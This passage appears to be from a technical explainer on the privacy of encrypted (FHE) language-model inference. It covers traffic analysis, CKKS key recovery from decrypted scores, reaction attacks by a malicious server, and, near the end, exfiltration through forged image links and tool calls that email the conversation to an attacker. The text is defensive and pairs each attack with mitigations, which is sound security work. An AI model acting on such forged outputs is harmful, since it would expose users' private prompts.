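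### Guessing the topic of an ordinary chat

Packet sizes and arrival times can reveal a lot about a conversation. Ordinary web encryption adds a constant number of bytes to each message, and chatbots usually send their answers token by token. If the constant is 100 bytes, the tokens "Avoid", " ibu" and "profen" travel as packets of 105, 104 and 106 bytes. In an attack by Weiss and colleagues, an eavesdropper subtracts the constant to get the token lengths, then uses a specially trained language model to suggest sentences that fit them.

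McDonald and Bar Or (2025), in *Whisper Leak*, tried to identify the topic of a conversation rather than its wording. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal and sent each version 100 times to each of 28 hosted models. They mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora and recorded the size and arrival time of every packet in the answers. Then they trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering conversations, keeping 20 of the 100 versions for testing. A classifier scores 100% if it ranks every money-laundering conversation above all the others, and about 50% if it guesses. For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier for that model scored at least 97%.

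For the same 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or project that an eavesdropper could catch a fifth of the conversations about money laundering with no false alarms, even if only one conversation in 10,000 were on that topic. The evidence for this projection is thin. The paper's figures imply that each test included only about 2,300 unrelated questions, since one false alarm among that many would produce exactly the 10.5% precision reported for several models when the classifier catches half the target conversations. That is too few to show how many false alarms 10,000 unrelated conversations would cause. McDonald and Bar Or advise caution about the projection, though they also think a real eavesdropper could do better with more data.

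McDonald and Bar Or also tested three defences. Adding random padding to each token lowered the score for one model from 97.5% to 92.9%. Sending five tokens at a time lowered it from 98.2% to 94.8% for another, and inserting fake packets lowered it from 98.1% to 93.3% but typically increased traffic to two to three times its original volume. OpenAI and Microsoft have since added random padding. McDonald and Bar Or think this probably removes the practical risk from current techniques, but padding does not hide timing.

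### What remains visible under FHE

The provider of an ordinary chatbot can read the prompt, so it doesn't need traffic analysis. Under FHE, the provider is in much the same position as an eavesdropper on encrypted traffic, but with fewer clues. Ciphertexts with the same settings are the same size, whichever token they contain. This removes the clue that was most useful to McDonald and Bar Or. For Mistral Large, packet sizes alone gave a score of 100%, while timing alone gave at most 64%.

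The time between tokens also becomes much less informative. Ordinary servers take shortcuts that depend on the text. In speculative decoding, for example, a small model drafts several tokens and the large model checks them, which is faster when the text is predictable. Some servers also reuse stored work when a prompt begins like a recent one, so an attacker can time their own requests to find out what other people have asked. A server that works on ciphertexts can't take these shortcuts, since it can't see whether a draft was right or whether two prompts match. It performs the same additions, multiplications, rotations and refreshes for every encrypted prompt of a given length. Fan and colleagues can therefore treat the running time as public without revealing anything about the prompt beyond its length.

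The number of tokens in the answer usually remains visible. McDonald and Bar Or describe an earlier attack that uses only this number, which an eavesdropper can estimate from the total response time. The attack can reveal the target language of a translation, or the category a model assigns to a text, if typical answers differ in length. Suppose a clinic has a model label each patient's notes either "healthy" or "refer to a specialist as soon as possible". A server that counts the tokens learns every patient's result without decrypting anything. Someone watching the network could do the same, since each token of a streamed answer adds about 9 KB to Bel-0's traffic.

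To hide an answer's length, the client can keep sending encrypted embeddings of meaningless tokens after the answer has ended. At Bel-0's speed of 1.7 tokens per second, a 40-token answer takes about 24 seconds. If the client padded every answer to 385 tokens, the most that fit after a 128-token prompt, each one would take almost four minutes. Rounding the length up to the next power of two is faster. The 40-token answer would then take 38 seconds, and the server would learn only that the answer had between 33 and 64 tokens. The clinic could instead choose labels of equal length.

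Prompts can be padded too. With eight embeddings to a ciphertext, as in the earlier example, the patient's ten tokens fill two ciphertexts, which shows that the prompt has between 9 and 16 tokens. Padding it to 128 tokens would increase the upload from 1 MB to 8 MB, adding about half a second at 100 megabits per second. The extra computation is a bigger drawback, because the server has to process 128 tokens every time. The model must also ignore the padding, so the client would have to send an encrypted marker showing where the real prompt begins.

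| What the server could observe | Visible under FHE? | How to hide it | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Account and network address | Yes | Shared gateway or anonymity network | The evaluation keys still link requests |
| Time and frequency of requests | Yes | Dummy requests on a fixed schedule | A full encrypted computation for each |
| Prompt length | Usually | Padding to a fixed length | Larger upload, more computation |
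| Answer length | Usually | Padding, or rounding up the length | Computing unneeded tokens |
| Length of each token's text | No | | |
| Delays caused by the content | No, apart from the client's own delays | | |

All this assumes that the client encrypts the whole prompt. Al Badawi and colleagues found that only 20% of the systems they surveyed both do this and run a standard, unmodified model.

### Calculating the key from a decrypted result

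In the toy example, the client adds two encrypted numbers and gets the ciphertext (66,666, 36,854), which decrypts to 3,501, or 3.501 after division by the scale. Suppose the client's software includes 3.501 in an error report to the server. The server still has the ciphertext and knows that decryption means calculating $b+a\cdot s$. It can therefore write

$$a\cdot s = 3{,}501-36{,}854=-33{,}353\equiv 66{,}650 \pmod{100{,}003}.$$

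To find $s$, it has to divide 66,650 by 66,666 on the clock of 100,003 numbers. Multiplying by 12,500 does this, because 66,666 × 12,500 leaves a remainder of 1. The result is

$$s\equiv 66{,}650\times 12{,}500\equiv 7 \pmod{100{,}003}.$$

The random error in the ciphertext should prevent this, but CKKS leaves the same error in the decrypted result, so the error cancels when the server subtracts that result from the ciphertext. The server can do this without knowing what the client encrypted or breaking the protocol.

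Li and Micciancio discovered this attack in *On the Security of Homomorphic Encryption on Approximate Numbers* (2021). In real CKKS, an attacker can recover the whole key from a single ciphertext if the polynomial $a$ has an inverse. The attacker must first convert the client's decimal numbers back into a polynomial with whole-number coefficients. The conversion is exact if the computer's rounding errors stay below one half for each coefficient.

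Li and Micciancio tried the attack on several open-source libraries, including Microsoft's SEAL and IBM's HElib. They filled ciphertexts with 32,768 numbers and calculated variances, exponentials and logistic functions, running each setting 100 times. In most settings, they recovered the key every time. Each run took between a few seconds and a minute, most of it spent creating keys and computing on ciphertexts. By the usual estimates, breaking the encryption without the decrypted result would have taken far more than $2^{256}$ operations. The attack failed in some runs with very large numbers because of rounding errors. They describe a second method for such cases, but its lattices were too large for existing software.

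The tests of the attack included no computation as long as a language model's, but longer computations made no significant difference to the attack. The encrypted scores that a model produces for the next token have the same form as any other CKKS ciphertext. A client that decrypted one full ciphertext's worth of these scores and uploaded them at full precision could therefore be giving the server its secret key, which would let the server read every prompt the client had sent under that key.

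### Raw scores, rounded numbers and chosen tokens

Rounding a result before sharing it makes the attack much harder. If the client in the toy example publishes 3.5, the server can only narrow the full value to between about 3,450 and 3,550. Each possible value gives a different key. For instance, 3,500 gives 87,510 and 3,502 gives 12,507. A second rounded result would usually identify the right key here, because the toy example has only one unknown with few possible values. A real key has tens of thousands of unknown coefficients, and rounding leaves the server with something like the Ring-LWE problem again.

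Li and Micciancio suggest choosing the settings so that, with high probability, rounding gives the same result as it would without the error. The published number then depends only on the message, so the error can't leak through it. Rounding without such care is less reliable because when the exact result is very close to a rounding boundary, the error can determine whether the last digit is rounded up or down.

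Choosing a token rounds 128,256 scores to a single choice, so the error matters only when the highest scores are nearly equal. This does happen, as Kanpak and Unat's encrypted runs sometimes chose different tokens from the unencrypted model. A published answer could therefore contain slight traces of the error. Recovering a key from those traces would be far harder than recovering it from raw scores, but sharing only text doesn't prove that the key is safe.

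In normal operation, even the chosen token goes back to the server only in encrypted form, so IND-CPA covers it. Suvanto writes in *Ind-cpa-d insecurity of approximate and exact homomorphic encryption schemes* that IND-CPA is enough against honest-but-curious adversaries, and that a stronger guarantee is needed only if they can learn some decrypted results.

### IND-CPA-D

Li and Micciancio call the stronger guarantee IND-CPA-D, where the D refers to decryption. As in the IND-CPA game, a referee tosses a coin and the attacker tries to guess how it landed. The attacker submits pairs of messages, and the referee encrypts either the first message of every pair or the second, depending on the coin. The attacker can then have the referee compute any supported function on these ciphertexts and decrypt the result. The referee refuses to decrypt if the function's exact result would differ between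 the first and second messages, since that would give the coin away immediately. The scheme is IND-CPA-D secure if, for every feasible attacker $A$,

$$\big|\Pr[A=1\mid \text{first messages}]-\Pr[A=1\mid \text{second messages}]\big|$$

is negligibly small.

CKKS in its original form fails this test easily. The attacker submits the pair (1.5, 1.5) and asks for the decryption, which the referee allows because the messages are equal. The attacker receives 1.503 and uses it to calculate the key. It can then decrypt all the other ciphertexts and learn the result of the coin flip. With an exact scheme, the attacker would have received 1.5, which it already knew. Li and Micciancio use this reasoning to prove that IND-CPA and IND-CPA-D are equivalent for schemes that decrypt correctly except with negligible probability.

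The attacker in this game can choose both the messages and the functions, so it has more freedom than a server that only runs an agreed language model. But it never submits a tampered ciphertext, which a malicious server could do.

### Noise flooding

A client that has to share numerical results can first add random noise much larger than the error it wants to hide, a technique called *noise flooding*. In the toy example, the client might add −212 to 3,501 and publish 3.289. A server that tries the attack then gets 50,088 instead of 7. The noise also makes the published result less accurate, since the true sum is 3.5.

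Li, Micciancio and two colleagues worked out how much noise is enough in *Securing Approximate Homomorphic Encryption Using Differential Privacy* (2022). OpenFHE, an open-source library, uses a formula based on their work:

$$\sigma_{\text{noise}}=\sqrt{12\,k}\;\cdot 2^{\nu/2}\cdot\sigma_{\text{error}}.$$

Here $\sigma_{\text{error}}$ is the estimated size of the error, $k$ is the number of decrypted results that the client will share, and $\nu$ sets the level of protection. With $\nu=30$, the attacker's advantage in the game should be at most about one in a billion. For a single result, the noise then has to be about 113,500 times as large as the error, which destroys about five decimal digits. To keep the result useful, the client has to start with about five extra digits of precision, which makes the numbers larger and the computation slower.

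Bossuat, Costache and colleagues say that flooding substantially reduces efficiency, and they examine rounding CKKS results to exact values as an alternative.

### Attacks on weak flooding

Flooding works only if the client doesn't underestimate the error. Guo, Nabokov and colleagues, in *Key Recovery Attacks on Approximate Homomorphic Encryption with Non-Worst-Case Noise Flooding Countermeasures* (2024), exploited such an underestimate in OpenFHE. If someone adds 100 ciphertexts with independent errors, many of the errors cancel and the total is typically only ten times as large as one of them. Adding 100 copies of the same ciphertext makes the error 100 times as large. OpenFHE's estimate was appropriate for independent errors, so it was too low for the attack, which added copies of one ciphertext.

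With $t$ copies, the client shares a result that contains $t$ times the original error $e$, plus the flooding noise. The attacker knows the message, so it can isolate this sum and divide by $t$:

$$\frac{t\cdot e+\text{noise}}{t}=e+\frac{\text{noise}}{t}.$$

The flooding noise grows only with $\sqrt t$, so for large $t$ the last term almost disappears. Guo and colleagues used $t=2^{57}$, which takes only 57 doublings. By their figures, this leaves noise of about 0.1, which rounding removes because the error is a whole number. They recovered the key in all 100 trials, each time from a single shared result. Preparing the ciphertext took 2.7 seconds and calculating the key took about a minute.

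Guo and colleagues also examined a proposal to derive the noise from the ciphertext itself, so that an attacker can't average it away by requesting the same decryption repeatedly. The attacker can get around this by requesting decryptions of twice the ciphertext, three times the ciphertext and so on, since each has different noise. Against HElib, which tracks the largest error that could occur, this would take millions of decryptions, so they still consider its keys safe from this attack. But HElib also lets developers replace the worst-case bound with a smaller one from their own tests, which could make the faster attack possible.

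Alexandru, Al Badawi and colleagues (2024) reply that these attacks misuse OpenFHE, because the attacker runs a computation incompatible with the one used to estimate the error. Guo and colleagues say they used the same function for both in their main test, so the two groups seem to disagree about what counts as the same computation. Alexandru and colleagues accept that the attacks are legitimate under the general definition of IND-CPA-D, but object that this definition ignores the application and often requires impractically large parameters. They propose instead that a developer declare in advance which computations the application will perform and choose parameters that are secure for those.

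This suits an honest-but-curious language-model server well, because the model, its polynomials and the order of operations are fixed before the first prompt arrives, and such a server won't add a ciphertext to itself $2^{57}$ times. The developer still has to allow for unusual prompts, which can produce larger errors than the test prompts did. The declaration also can't stop a server from ignoring it.

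### Attacks on exact schemes

Common implementations of schemes that remove the error during decryption were also vulnerable, although such schemes once seemed immune. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues showed this in *On the practical CPAD security of “exact” and threshold FHE schemes* (2024), as did Cheon, Choe and colleagues (2024). The affected schemes include BFV, BGV and TFHE, the scheme ROSETTA uses for its tables.

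Their attacks exploit the rare cases in which an exact scheme decrypts incorrectly. Suppose a version of the toy scheme rounds every result to the nearest 1,000, so that an encryption of zero with an error of 3 decrypts to exactly 0. An attacker adds copies of this ciphertext together. The sum of 166 copies has an error of 498 and still decrypts to 0, but one more copy raises the error to 501, and the client gets 1,000. An error of 2 would have caused the first wrong result at 250 copies, and an error of 4 at 125. The attacker therefore learns the error by seeing how many copies it takes to produce a wrong result, and can then solve for the key as before.

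Li and Micciancio's proof of equivalence doesn't cover these implementations, because it assumes that decryption errors are negligibly rare. Developers had often accepted a higher failure rate. Zama's *Drifting Towards Better Error Probabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption* explains that this makes the computation faster and saves memory. Liu, Wang and Fisch (2025) note that developers can mitigate the attacks by making failures during bootstrapping negligibly rare. Security also depends on how the application uses the scheme. Checri, Clet and colleagues (2026) argue in *Impossibility of CPAD security for a class of FHE schemes* that the basic versions of BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE can't achieve CPAD security in some modes of operation.

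### What libraries and language-model systems do

Developers of the main CKKS libraries responded to Li and Micciancio's attack in different ways. According to OpenFHE's *Making CKKS More Secure*, the developers of its predecessor, PALISADE, added Gaussian noise to decrypted results before the attack became public. HElib's developers warn in *CKKS security* that the usual guarantee may not be enough for approximate schemes, even against passive attackers. Guo and colleagues report that Microsoft's SEAL doesn't allow users to share decrypted results. A developer who switches libraries may therefore lose a protection without noticing, because the same decryption call can return a result with added noise in one library and without it in another.

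Language-model systems such as Themis mostly avoid the problem by keeping decrypted values on the client, where flooding would only reduce accuracy. But their designers can't control what the client's software does with the scores afterwards.

### How decrypted values get back to the server

Debugging is perhaps the easiest way to leak a key by accident. Encrypted models sometimes return nonsense when a number leaves its expected range, and a developer will look at the decrypted scores to find out why. If the client's software attaches those scores to a crash report, the provider receives both the ciphertext and its decryption. An application can expose the same pair less visibly if it records token probabilities for quality control and keeps the logs with the same cloud company. An employee with access to both the ciphertexts and the logs, or a thief who copied the server's disks, could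 calculate the key without touching the model. Error reports should leave out the scores, or the developer should reproduce the fault with a test prompt and a throwaway key.

A later request in plain text usually reveals content from the encrypted exchange without exposing the key. After reading the encrypted service's answer, the patient might ask an ordinary chatbot from the same provider, "Is paracetamol safer for kidneys?" The provider can link the two requests by account and time, and guess the first question from the second. Bel-0's current limits encourage this behaviour. It accepts only one prompt per conversation and keeps no history, so a follow-up question has to repeat the context within 128 tokens. Belfort says longer conversations would require sending the encrypted history with every request. A user who instead pastes the earlier answer into an ordinary chatbot reveals all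 of it to the provider.

A program can also expose decrypted numbers to the provider. Suppose a company uses an encrypted model to turn a document into an embedding, decrypts the vector and sends it to an ordinary search service run by the same provider. The provider could then try to reconstruct the text from the embedding, as in the attacks on unencrypted vectors. If the vector fills a ciphertext and the client hasn't rounded it or added flooding noise, the provider could also calculate the secret key and decrypt documents that the company never searched for.

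If a hospital keeps its secret key on a gateway and the gateway sends raw scores to a staff laptop, a user who also gets the matching ciphertext can calculate the key and read colleagues' prompts. The gateway can avoid this by choosing the tokens itself and sending only the text.

Threshold decryption shares results by design. Suppose two hospitals hold the two shares of the toy key, 60,000 and 40,010. If the first hospital sees the unprotected result 3,501, it can calculate $s=7$ just as the server did, and can then decrypt anything without the second hospital's consent. Both hospitals therefore have to add noise to their contributions. The first might send 40,256 instead of 40,006, and the second 26,464 instead of 26,644. The sum then decrypts to 3.571 instead of 3.501, and the attack gives the wrong key, 74,983. Checri, Sirdey and colleagues found that existing threshold versions of BFV,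 BGV and CKKS are particularly vulnerable without such noise.

The noise has to grow with the number of shared results, which is a problem for chatbots. If the hospitals jointly decrypt the scores for every token of a 400-token answer, with four ciphertexts per token, they share 1,600 results. By OpenFHE's formula, each result then needs 40 times as much noise as a single result would, and a second answer under the same key further increases the number of shared results. If the server chose the tokens under encryption, as in Kanpak and Unat's system, the hospitals would need to decrypt only the finished answer.

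## What a malicious server can do by changing the computation

An intruder who controls the server can change the patient's answer without being able to read it. Anyone with the public and evaluation keys can compute on the ciphertexts, and FHE doesn't restrict them to the computation the client asked for. Cryptographers call such ciphertexts *malleable*. Tampering also threatens secrecy, because an intruder who can see how the client reacts to bad answers can learn its prompts, and eventually its secret key, piece by piece.

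### Altered answers and substituted models

In the toy example, the ciphertext (66,666, 36,854) decrypts to 3.501. If the server adds 1,000 to the second number, the ciphertext decrypts to 4.501. The server can do this without knowing the original value, and the client can't tell the new pair from the result of an honest computation.

The server can alter a language model's scores in the same way. Suppose the patient's device decrypts the scores and picks each token. For the first token, the server adds 50 to the score of "Yes" and leaves the other 128,255 scores alone. The device picks "Yes", encrypts the token's embedding and sends it back. The server then runs the model unaltered, and the model will probably continue with a fluent justification for taking ibuprofen.

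An attacker could also put a hidden instruction in front of the encrypted prompt, such as one to recommend a particular painkiller. This takes no special technique, since Park and colleagues' system already combines public and encrypted tokens for legitimate reasons. The tampering can also depend on the topic. The server can compute an encrypted flag that is 1 if the prompt mentions ibuprofen and 0 otherwise, then multiply its changes by that flag. Only people who mention ibuprofen would get the altered advice, and the attacker would never learn who they were.

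A dishonest provider has a simpler motive, which is to save money. Encrypted inference is expensive, and running a model with 1 billion parameters instead of 8 billion would save most of the computing bill. The server could delay its reply to hide the faster computation. It could save even more by ignoring the prompt and encrypting a stock answer with the client's public key. Viand and colleagues point out that a server can ignore the client's data while still running the agreed program. Many steps in a model multiply the client's data by one set of numbers, $w_1$, and add another, $w_2$. The server supplies both sets, and if it sets $w_1$ to zero, the result is $w_2$ whatever the client sent.

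Belfort acknowledges that Bel-0 offers no proof of correct computation and that its server could run a different model and return the result as a valid encryption. It says this is not a weakness of encrypted computing, because "none of the conventional cloud AI services offer such proofs". That is a fair comparison of proofs, but tampering is harder to notice under encryption and can do more damage. Staff at a conventional provider can read the answers and may notice that an intruder's model has started to promote a painkiller, whereas staff at an encrypted service see only ciphertexts. A wrong answer can also help reveal an encrypted prompt to the server, while a conventional provider could read the prompt anyway.

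### Learning a prompt from retries

Suppose the intruder has kept the ciphertexts of the patient's question about ibuprofen, and the patient still uses the same key. The server can compute the encrypted answer to any yes-or-no question about the stored prompt, 1 for yes or 0 for no, but can't read it. When the patient next asks something, the server computes the correct scores, multiplies the encrypted 1 or 0 by large random numbers, and adds the products to the scores. If the hidden value is 0, the patient gets a normal answer. If it is 1, the patient gets gibberish and probably tries again, and the intruder learns from the retry that the answer was yes.

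The small embedding table from earlier shows how such questions identify a token. The server first tests whether the first number in the embedding is positive, which is true of "kidneys" (0.2) and "liver" (0.3) but not of "failing" (−0.7). It then tests whether the second number is above −0.45, which is true of "liver" (−0.4) but not of "kidneys" (−0.5). If the patient retries after the first question but not after the second, the token is "kidneys".

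Each well-chosen question halves the number of candidate tokens. Seventeen questions can distinguish $2^{17}=131{,}072$ possibilities, so about 17 observed reactions identify one token from a real vocabulary of 128,256, and about 170 identify all ten tokens of the patient's question. An attacker who only wants a particular fact needs far fewer. The server could append "Does this person have kidney disease?" to the encrypted prompt, run the model, and turn the encrypted scores for "Yes" and "No" into the hidden 1 or 0. One reaction would then reveal the model's answer.

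This attack is derived from how FHE works, not from a published experiment on a language model. It works only if the client is still using the key, decrypts what the server returns, and reacts in a way the server can see. Reactions can mislead the server, since patients repeat questions for other reasons, but it can repeat the test several times to be more certain. The attack is harder to notice because computations also fail without one, for example when a number leaves its expected range.

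In systems where the client picks each token, a malicious server can learn about the prompt without causing an error, because it can see how long the answer is. The server can lower the score of the marker that ends the answer, then raise it at a position that depends on the stored prompt. Suppose answers can have up to 385 tokens, as with a 128-token prompt in Bel-0. The server divides the vocabulary into 385 groups of at most 334 tokens and makes the answer end after $j$ tokens if the secret token is in group $j$. A second answer, ending at one of 334 positions, identifies the token within its group. Two answers would thus reveal as much as 17 retries. This too is a derivation. The encrypted comparisons would take a lot of computation, but a malicious server can offset that by running a smaller model.

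### From the prompt to the secret key

The server can use the same method to target the secret key $s$, because the evaluation keys are encryptions of functions of $s$ under $s$ itself. It can compute the answer to a yes-or-no question about those functions, as it does about a prompt. A client could refuse to decrypt the obvious ciphertext of its own key, the pair $a=1$, $b=0$, but Viand and colleagues note that the encryptions in the evaluation keys look like any other ciphertext.

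The server can also make a suitable ciphertext from the public key, which is an encryption of zero. In the toy scheme, with $a=12{,}345$ and an error of 3, the public key is (12,345, 13,591). The server adds the scale, 1,000, to the first number. Decryption now gives

$$13{,}591+13{,}345\times 7=107{,}006\equiv 7{,}003,$$

or 7.003 after division by the scale, which is the secret key plus a small error. The server can't read this result, but it can multiply it, shift it and send it to the client.

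*Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity* (Bian, Choe and colleagues, October 2026) turned this into a full attack on CKKS. A real key is a polynomial whose coefficients are usually −1, 0 or 1. After the shift, the server uses rotation keys to move each coefficient into its own position in an encrypted vector. Bootstrapping includes this step, so a server that can bootstrap already has the keys it needs. The server then multiplies the encrypted vector by a vector with a 4 in one position and zeros everywhere else, which leaves four times one coefficient. The client in the paper's tests accepts a result only if every number lies between −1 and 1.

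| Coefficient | First result | Client's reaction | Second result, after subtracting 4 | Client's reaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | Accepts | Not needed | |
| 1 | 4 | Rejects | 0 | Accepts |
| −1 | −4 | Rejects | −8 | Rejects |

The server therefore needs at most two reactions to learn each coefficient. In an ordinary key of this kind, about two-thirds of the coefficients are nonzero, so recovering a key with 65,536 coefficients takes about 109,000 reactions.

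Sparse keys are much easier to recover because most of their coefficients are zero. The server can test thousands of positions at once, and if the client accepts, all of them are zero. If the client rejects a group, the server splits it and tests each half. Bian and colleagues located all 128 nonzero coefficients in a key of 65,536 with 1,801 reactions. Finding the signs took no further reactions, because once the positions are known, only 128 unknowns remain in the public key's equations. A standard lattice program solved a problem of that size in 25 minutes. Park and colleagues use sparse keys in their system for Llama-2-7B, but whether the attack would work against it depends on what the client does with bad results.

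Every run of the attack recovered the whole key, though the client was a test program rather than a deployed service. Reaction attacks have a long history, which Bian and colleagues trace to Bleichenbacher's work on conventional public-key encryption. The survey *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes one against two exact FHE schemes, in which a malicious server slightly alters stored ciphertexts until they decrypt wrongly and the unsuspecting client reports the errors. The attacker also times the server's operations so that fewer reports are needed.

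| Scheme and key | Client responses needed | Source |
|---|---|---|
| FHEW, 500 bits | 7,565 | *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* |
| TFHE, 630 bits | 19,838 | *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* |
| CKKS, 65,536 coefficients, 128 nonzero | 1,801 | Bian and colleagues |
| CKKS, 65,536 coefficients, about two-thirds nonzero | About 109,000 | Bian and colleagues |

All these attacks work with a small signal. If the server could see the entire decrypted result, one tampered ciphertext might be enough. *Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) shows this for the BFV scheme in Microsoft's SEAL library.

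A patient who asks three questions a day would need more than a year and a half to produce 1,801 reactions, and would give up on a service that kept failing. But a hospital gateway that sends one request a minute and automatically repeats any that fail produces 1,801 reactions in 30 hours and 109,000 in 76 days. If employees share a key, all their reactions contribute to the same attack, and its success exposes all their prompts.

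Earlier attacks resubmitted near-copies of one ciphertext, which a client could spot in a log. Bian and colleagues add a fresh encryption of zero to each test, so no two look related. They can also add the test to an honest result, so the client gets a correct answer whenever the coefficient is zero. The client could still notice a high failure rate, because with an ordinary key it would reject about 60% of the results.

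### Protocols in which the client re-encrypts

Akavia and Vald (2021) proved in *On the Privacy of Protocols based on CPA-Secure Homomorphic Encryption* that IND-CPA is not enough to guarantee privacy when the client picks each token and sends it back encrypted, even though the server never sees a decrypted number.

The adversary is a malicious server. The client generates its keys honestly, encrypts its input and follows the protocol. During the computation, the server can send the client any ciphertexts, and the client decrypts them, applies an agreed function and returns the result encrypted. The function can be as simple as re-encrypting the decrypted value, which some protocols use to avoid bootstrapping.

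*Achievable CCA2 Relaxation for Homomorphic Encryption*, the later peer-reviewed version by Akavia, Gentry and colleagues, sets out the attack in full. They start with any IND-CPA-secure scheme and add a deliberate flaw. The modified scheme encrypts messages in pairs. Its public key contains an encryption of a random secret message $m^*$, plus a fingerprint that lets the encryption program recognise $m^*$ without revealing it. If the second message of a pair is $m^*$, the program outputs both messages unencrypted. The scheme is still IND-CPA secure, because an attacker can't work out $m^*$ from the fingerprint and so can't ask anyone to encrypt it.

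The server gets around this by pairing the client's encrypted input $x$ with the encryption of $m^*$ from the public key and asking the client to refresh the pair. The client decrypts it, gets $(x, m^*)$, and encrypts it again. This sets off the trap, so the client sends the server all of $x$ in plain text in a single exchange.

Nobody would deploy this scheme, and the attack doesn't break CKKS. But it means that a proof of IND-CPA security isn't enough to show that a chatbot is private against a malicious server if the client re-encrypts tokens. Akavia and colleagues define a stronger property, funcCPA, which guarantees privacy in such protocols. It requires that an attacker can't tell which of two messages a ciphertext contains, even if the attacker can have ciphertexts of its choice decrypted, processed and re-encrypted. They prove that versions of the exact schemes BV, BGV and B/FV have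 this property if each level of the computation has its own independent keys. CKKS isn't among the schemes they name, and encrypted language models usually reuse the same keys for bootstrapping.

Clients also have to decide what to do with a ciphertext that doesn't decrypt properly. Nuida (2022), in *How to Handle Invalid Queries for Malicious-Private Protocols Based on Homomorphic Encryption*, shows that rejecting it can reveal the message. In the FHEW scheme, messages are 0 or 1, and a server can alter a ciphertext in a way that in effect adds 1 to the message. This turns a 0 into a valid 1 but makes a 1 invalid, so the server learns from a rejection that the message was 1. Nuida argued that Akavia and Vald had overlooked this. Akavia and colleagues reply that he analysed a different definition under the same name, and that their result holds as long as the security game handles invalid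 ciphertexts exactly as the real client does. Either way, the designer has to include the client's error handling in the security analysis.

Some designers avoid involving the client in the computation. *PowerSoftmax* (Zimerman, Adir and colleagues, 2026) replaces softmax with a function that is easier to compute under encryption, and cites Akavia and Vald's attack as a risk of protocols that need the client's help. Its system still assumes an honest-but-curious server. Nuida considers IND-CPA basically sufficient for privacy if the server has no contact with the client during the computation. That favours Kanpak and Unat's design, in which the server picks the tokens under encryption. However, the client still reacts to the finished answer, and if it sends another request under the same key, the server can learn from that.

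### Making the client's behaviour uniform

A client can block reaction attacks by behaving the same way whatever it decrypts. In one version, which Nuida calls a "silent abort", a client that receives an invalid ciphertext returns a random encryption of zero and continues as normal. He proves that this protects privacy if the scheme meets further conditions, including circular security. A chatbot client could do something similar by always requesting the same number of tokens at the same pace, and sending encrypted filler after the answer ends or once the text turns into nonsense. It would show the error only to the user. The extra tokens take as long to compute as the padding that hides an answer's length.

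A patient who repeats a question ten seconds after a bad answer also reveals the failure, even though encryption hides from the server that the question is the same. The client can hold the repeat until its next scheduled request, but it can't stop the patient from complaining to the provider's support desk, and an attacker at the provider could learn just as much from the complaint.

If uniform behaviour is impractical, Bian and colleagues recommend limiting the number of reactions per key and watching the failure rate, but they don't give a safe limit. A limit of 100 is far below the 1,801 reactions their attack on a sparse key needed, but it would protect prompts much less well. At 17 reactions per token, 100 reactions could reveal five tokens of the attacker's choice, or the answers to 100 yes-or-no questions about the patient.

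Changing keys helps against both attacks. When the client switches to a new key and deletes the old one, an attacker who has partly recovered the old key has to start again. The attacker also can't keep probing stored prompts encrypted under the old key, because the client can no longer decrypt anything computed from them. But the evaluation keys are too large to replace for each conversation. If the client changed its key every month, the attacker could still probe any prompt from the current month.

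Noise flooding, which protects decrypted results that the client has to share, doesn't help here. Bian and colleagues' test ciphertexts decrypt to about 4, while the client accepts at most 1. Noise large enough to hide that difference would also make the client reject honest results. Proofs of correct computation would let the client discard tampered ciphertexts, but the client would still have to avoid revealing anything else about what it decrypts.

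### A compromised website

An attacker who can change the client's software doesn't need any of these methods. An altered script on Bel-0's web page, for example, could send the attacker the typed question or the secret key. A key with 65,536 coefficients of −1, 0 or 1 fits in 16 KB, a small addition to a 0.5 MB prompt.

If the client sends a seed in place of the random half of each ciphertext, the script could also leak the key without sending any extra data. A seed is supposed to look random, so the script could replace it with an encrypted copy of the seed that generated the secret key, which only the attacker could recognise. Someone monitoring the patient's network would see requests of the usual size going to the usual server.

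A website can deliver the altered script to one chosen person, once, and the normal script to everyone else, so security researchers who inspect the site would find nothing wrong. According to Belfort's page, users' questions and answers stay on their device. If the browser stores that history for the site, a script from the site could read it, so one visit to an altered page could expose earlier conversations too.

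Users are safer if they install the client once instead of downloading it again for every conversation. The developer can sign each release and publish the source code, so that outsiders can rebuild the program and check that it matches the release. A public log of releases makes it harder to give one target a special version. Automatic updates bring back part of the risk, because whoever controls them can replace the program. A hospital could have its own staff review each version before installing it. Ideally, different organisations distribute the client and run the server, so that an intruder has to break into both.

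### Answers that send the question elsewhere

Even unaltered client software can reveal the prompt if it acts on what it decrypts. Many chat programs display images and links in answers. A malicious server can write an answer that is the address of an image on the attacker's website, with the patient's question added to the end of the address. If the program loads images automatically, it sends the question to the attacker in plain text.

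The server can write this answer without being able to read the question. It knows the attacker's address, so it can make those tokens win by raising their scores. For the rest, it has to produce scores that are highest for the tokens in the encrypted prompt. Given an encrypted embedding $e$, it computes

$$2\,e\cdot E_v-\lVert E_v\rVert^2$$

for every row $E_v$ of the embedding table. This score is highest for the row closest to $e$, and computing it takes only additions and multiplications by known numbers. For the "kidneys" embedding and the three-word table, the scores are 0.30 for "kidneys", 0.03 for "liver" and −0.88 for "failing". The client decrypts them, picks "kidneys" and adds it to the address.

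One automatically loaded image would therefore reveal all ten tokens of the patient's question. Learning them from reactions would take about 170 retries. The server could copy an older prompt the same way if the client still uses the same key. Like the retry attack, this one is a derivation, and it depends on how the client handles links.

Tool calls create the same vulnerability. When an assistant searches the web, sends email or runs programs for its user, the client software typically decrypts the model's instruction and carries it out. Even an unaltered model can leak information this way. If it generates a search for "ibuprofen kidney failure", the search company receives those words in plain text. A malicious server can also choose who receives the information, for example by writing an instruction to email the whole conversation to the attacker.

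A client for sensitive prompts should therefore display answers as plain text and load nothing automatically. Before it opens a link or runs a tool, it should show the user the full address or message it is about to send. It can also restrict tools to recipients the user approved before the conversation began. The list should exclude the provider's own websites, since an intruder on the server may control them too.

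Approval doesn't remove the leak entirely, because a click is also a reaction. The server could compute the encrypted answer to a yes-or-no question about the prompt and use it to choose between two harmless-looking links. The link the patient opens reveals the answer. Tools that run entirely on the device, such as a calculator or a search of the patient's own files, avoid this as long as anything the client sends back that depends on the result is encrypted and sent on the usual schedule.

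## How a client could check the server's computation

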